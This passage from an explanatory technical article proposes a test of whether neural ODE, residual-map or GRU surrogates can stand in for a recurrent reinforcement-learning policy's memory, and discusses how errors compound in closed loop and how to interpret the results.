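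The test also showed how errors combine. In an artificial task, the agent still performed perfectly with either of the two smallest codes inserted alone, but reached only 98% with both, even after further training to match the original agent's choices.

Koul and colleagues kept the original recurrent cell, so their test shows how much information the memory needs to hold but doesn't test a new rule for updating it. They also found Atari agents that made no meaningful use of their memory. Almost any surrogate would appear to work in such an agent, so a fair test has to first check that the agent uses its memory.

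### A direct test

The test should use at least two tasks that require memory, one in which the hidden state changes smoothly and one in which it makes large jumps. Researchers would train several policies on each task, with different random seeds and cell types. They would measure how much the return (the total reward in an episode) falls when they fix the hidden state at its average value. They would then record every hidden state, observation and action, including some runs with small random perturbations. They should set aside whole episodes for testing, because neighbouring steps are too similar to split between training and test data.

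For each latent dimension from one upward, they would fit three surrogates:

| Surrogate | Update over one step |
|---|---|
| Neural ODE | follow dz/dt = f(z, u) for one unit of time, using an accurate solver |
| Residual map | z(t+1) = z(t) + f(z(t), u(t)) |
| GRU | z(t+1) = GRU(z(t), u(t)) |

The neural ODE and the residual map should use the same architecture for f, so that they have the same number of parameters and differ only in whether time is continuous. The neural ODE needs several solver steps per network step, because with a single Euler step it would be identical to the residual map. A GRU with the same latent dimension usually has far fewer parameters, so the comparison should also include a larger GRU with a matching number of parameters.

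All the surrogates need the same readout, training schedule and tuning budget. The encoder should set z(0) from h(0) alone, so that it can't pass on information about later observations.

The first comparison is between the fixed points of the memory's one-step map and those of the surrogate's, along with the eigenvalues at those points, with the input held at values the policy often receives. The readout makes it possible to match the points' positions. Good agreement would show that the surrogate describes the memory well under constant input.

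Next, researchers would perturb the policy's hidden state, including along directions that the surrogate leaves out, and check whether the surrogate predicts the effect over the following steps. To extend this comparison to the policy and environment together, they would use paired runs with and without a small disturbance, as Li and colleagues did.

In the final comparison, the surrogate replaces the original recurrent cell as the policy's memory. At every step, it receives the new observation and updates z, and the readout converts z into a full hidden state. The policy's original output layer then chooses the action.

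The surrogate's return should be compared with the returns of the original policy and of the same policy with its memory fixed. If the original scores 90, the fixed-memory policy scores 30 and the surrogate scores 75, the surrogate has preserved 45 of the 60 points that memory adds, or 75%. The researchers should also check how often the surrogate and the original choose the same action after the same observations, because a different strategy can earn the same return.

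Another control would separate the error caused by compressing the hidden state from the error in the surrogate's predictions. Researchers would keep running the original cell, but at every step they would compress its hidden state to the surrogate's dimension and expand it again. This would test whether a few variables hold enough information, without requiring the surrogate to predict how they change.

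### Why errors can grow in a closed loop

On recorded episodes, a surrogate's mistakes cannot affect the next observation. Once the surrogate controls the agent, a small error can change an action, which changes the next observation and may lead to a larger error.

In the earlier example, the agent's deviation s grows by 20% per step without correction. A well-trained policy keeps s so small that the part of its hidden state that produces the correction hardly varies. If this part accounts for 0.1% of the hidden state's variance, a surrogate that leaves it out could still have an R² of 0.999. But if that surrogate controlled the agent, a deviation of 0.01 would grow to about 0.95 within 25 steps.

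Research on imitation learning, where one policy learns to copy another's actions, shows that this problem can be severe. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some seemingly harmless tasks, even the best possible learning method has a worst-case imitation error that grows exponentially with the length of the run, relative to its error on the expert's own data. A memory surrogate copies hidden states instead of actions, but it carries a similar risk.

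The problem is milder when actions are discrete, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). In a maze, for example, a small error in the hidden state often leaves the chosen move unchanged. For continuous actions, the paper's remedies include exploratory data, which is one reason to push the policy off its usual path during recording.

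The surrogate may also take the agent to states that are missing from the recordings. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) found a similar problem with surrogates of the agent's environment, a fluid heated from below. A surrogate trained on random actions could not predict a flow pattern that appeared only as the policy improved.

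With a policy, researchers can easily collect the missing data by letting the surrogate control the agent while the original network receives the same observations in parallel. They can then add the original network's hidden states to the training data as examples of what the surrogate should have represented. They should report the return both before and after this correction, since the difference shows how much of the failure came from unfamiliar states. Training the surrogate directly on reward would be a mistake, because it could learn a different strategy from the original network's.

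### How to read the results

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Neural ODE and residual map do equally well, and both beat the GRUs | The advantage seen in simulated recordings carries over, and does not depend on continuous time |
| Residual map wins at low dimensions, but the neural ODE catches up when it has more | The policy takes steps that a flow of the lower dimension cannot reproduce |
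| Neural ODE wins, mainly when there are few recordings | Assuming smooth motion helps the surrogate generalise |
| Small GRU does as well as the others | The policy's dynamics are simple, or resemble a GRU's because the policy uses one |
| Compressing the true state preserves the return, but all surrogates fail | The chosen variables are enough to select actions, but the surrogates do not predict how those variables change |
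| Compressing the true state already lowers the return | The policy needs more variables, or the compression discards the wrong ones |

The second explanation is easy to check, because the policy's exact Jacobian would reveal negative multipliers or directions that collapse in one step.

The three comparisons may also give conflicting results. A surrogate could match the fixed points and still get a poor return, either because it gets the motion between them wrong or because its errors grow in the closed loop. Running it on recorded observations would help distinguish these causes, since errors in the motion would show up there too. If the return is high but the fixed points are wrong, the surrogate can replace the memory on that task but doesn't explain it well. Its predictions would be most likely to fail if the agent had to wait longer than usual or received the same observation for many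 steps, because the state would then have time to approach the wrong fixed points.
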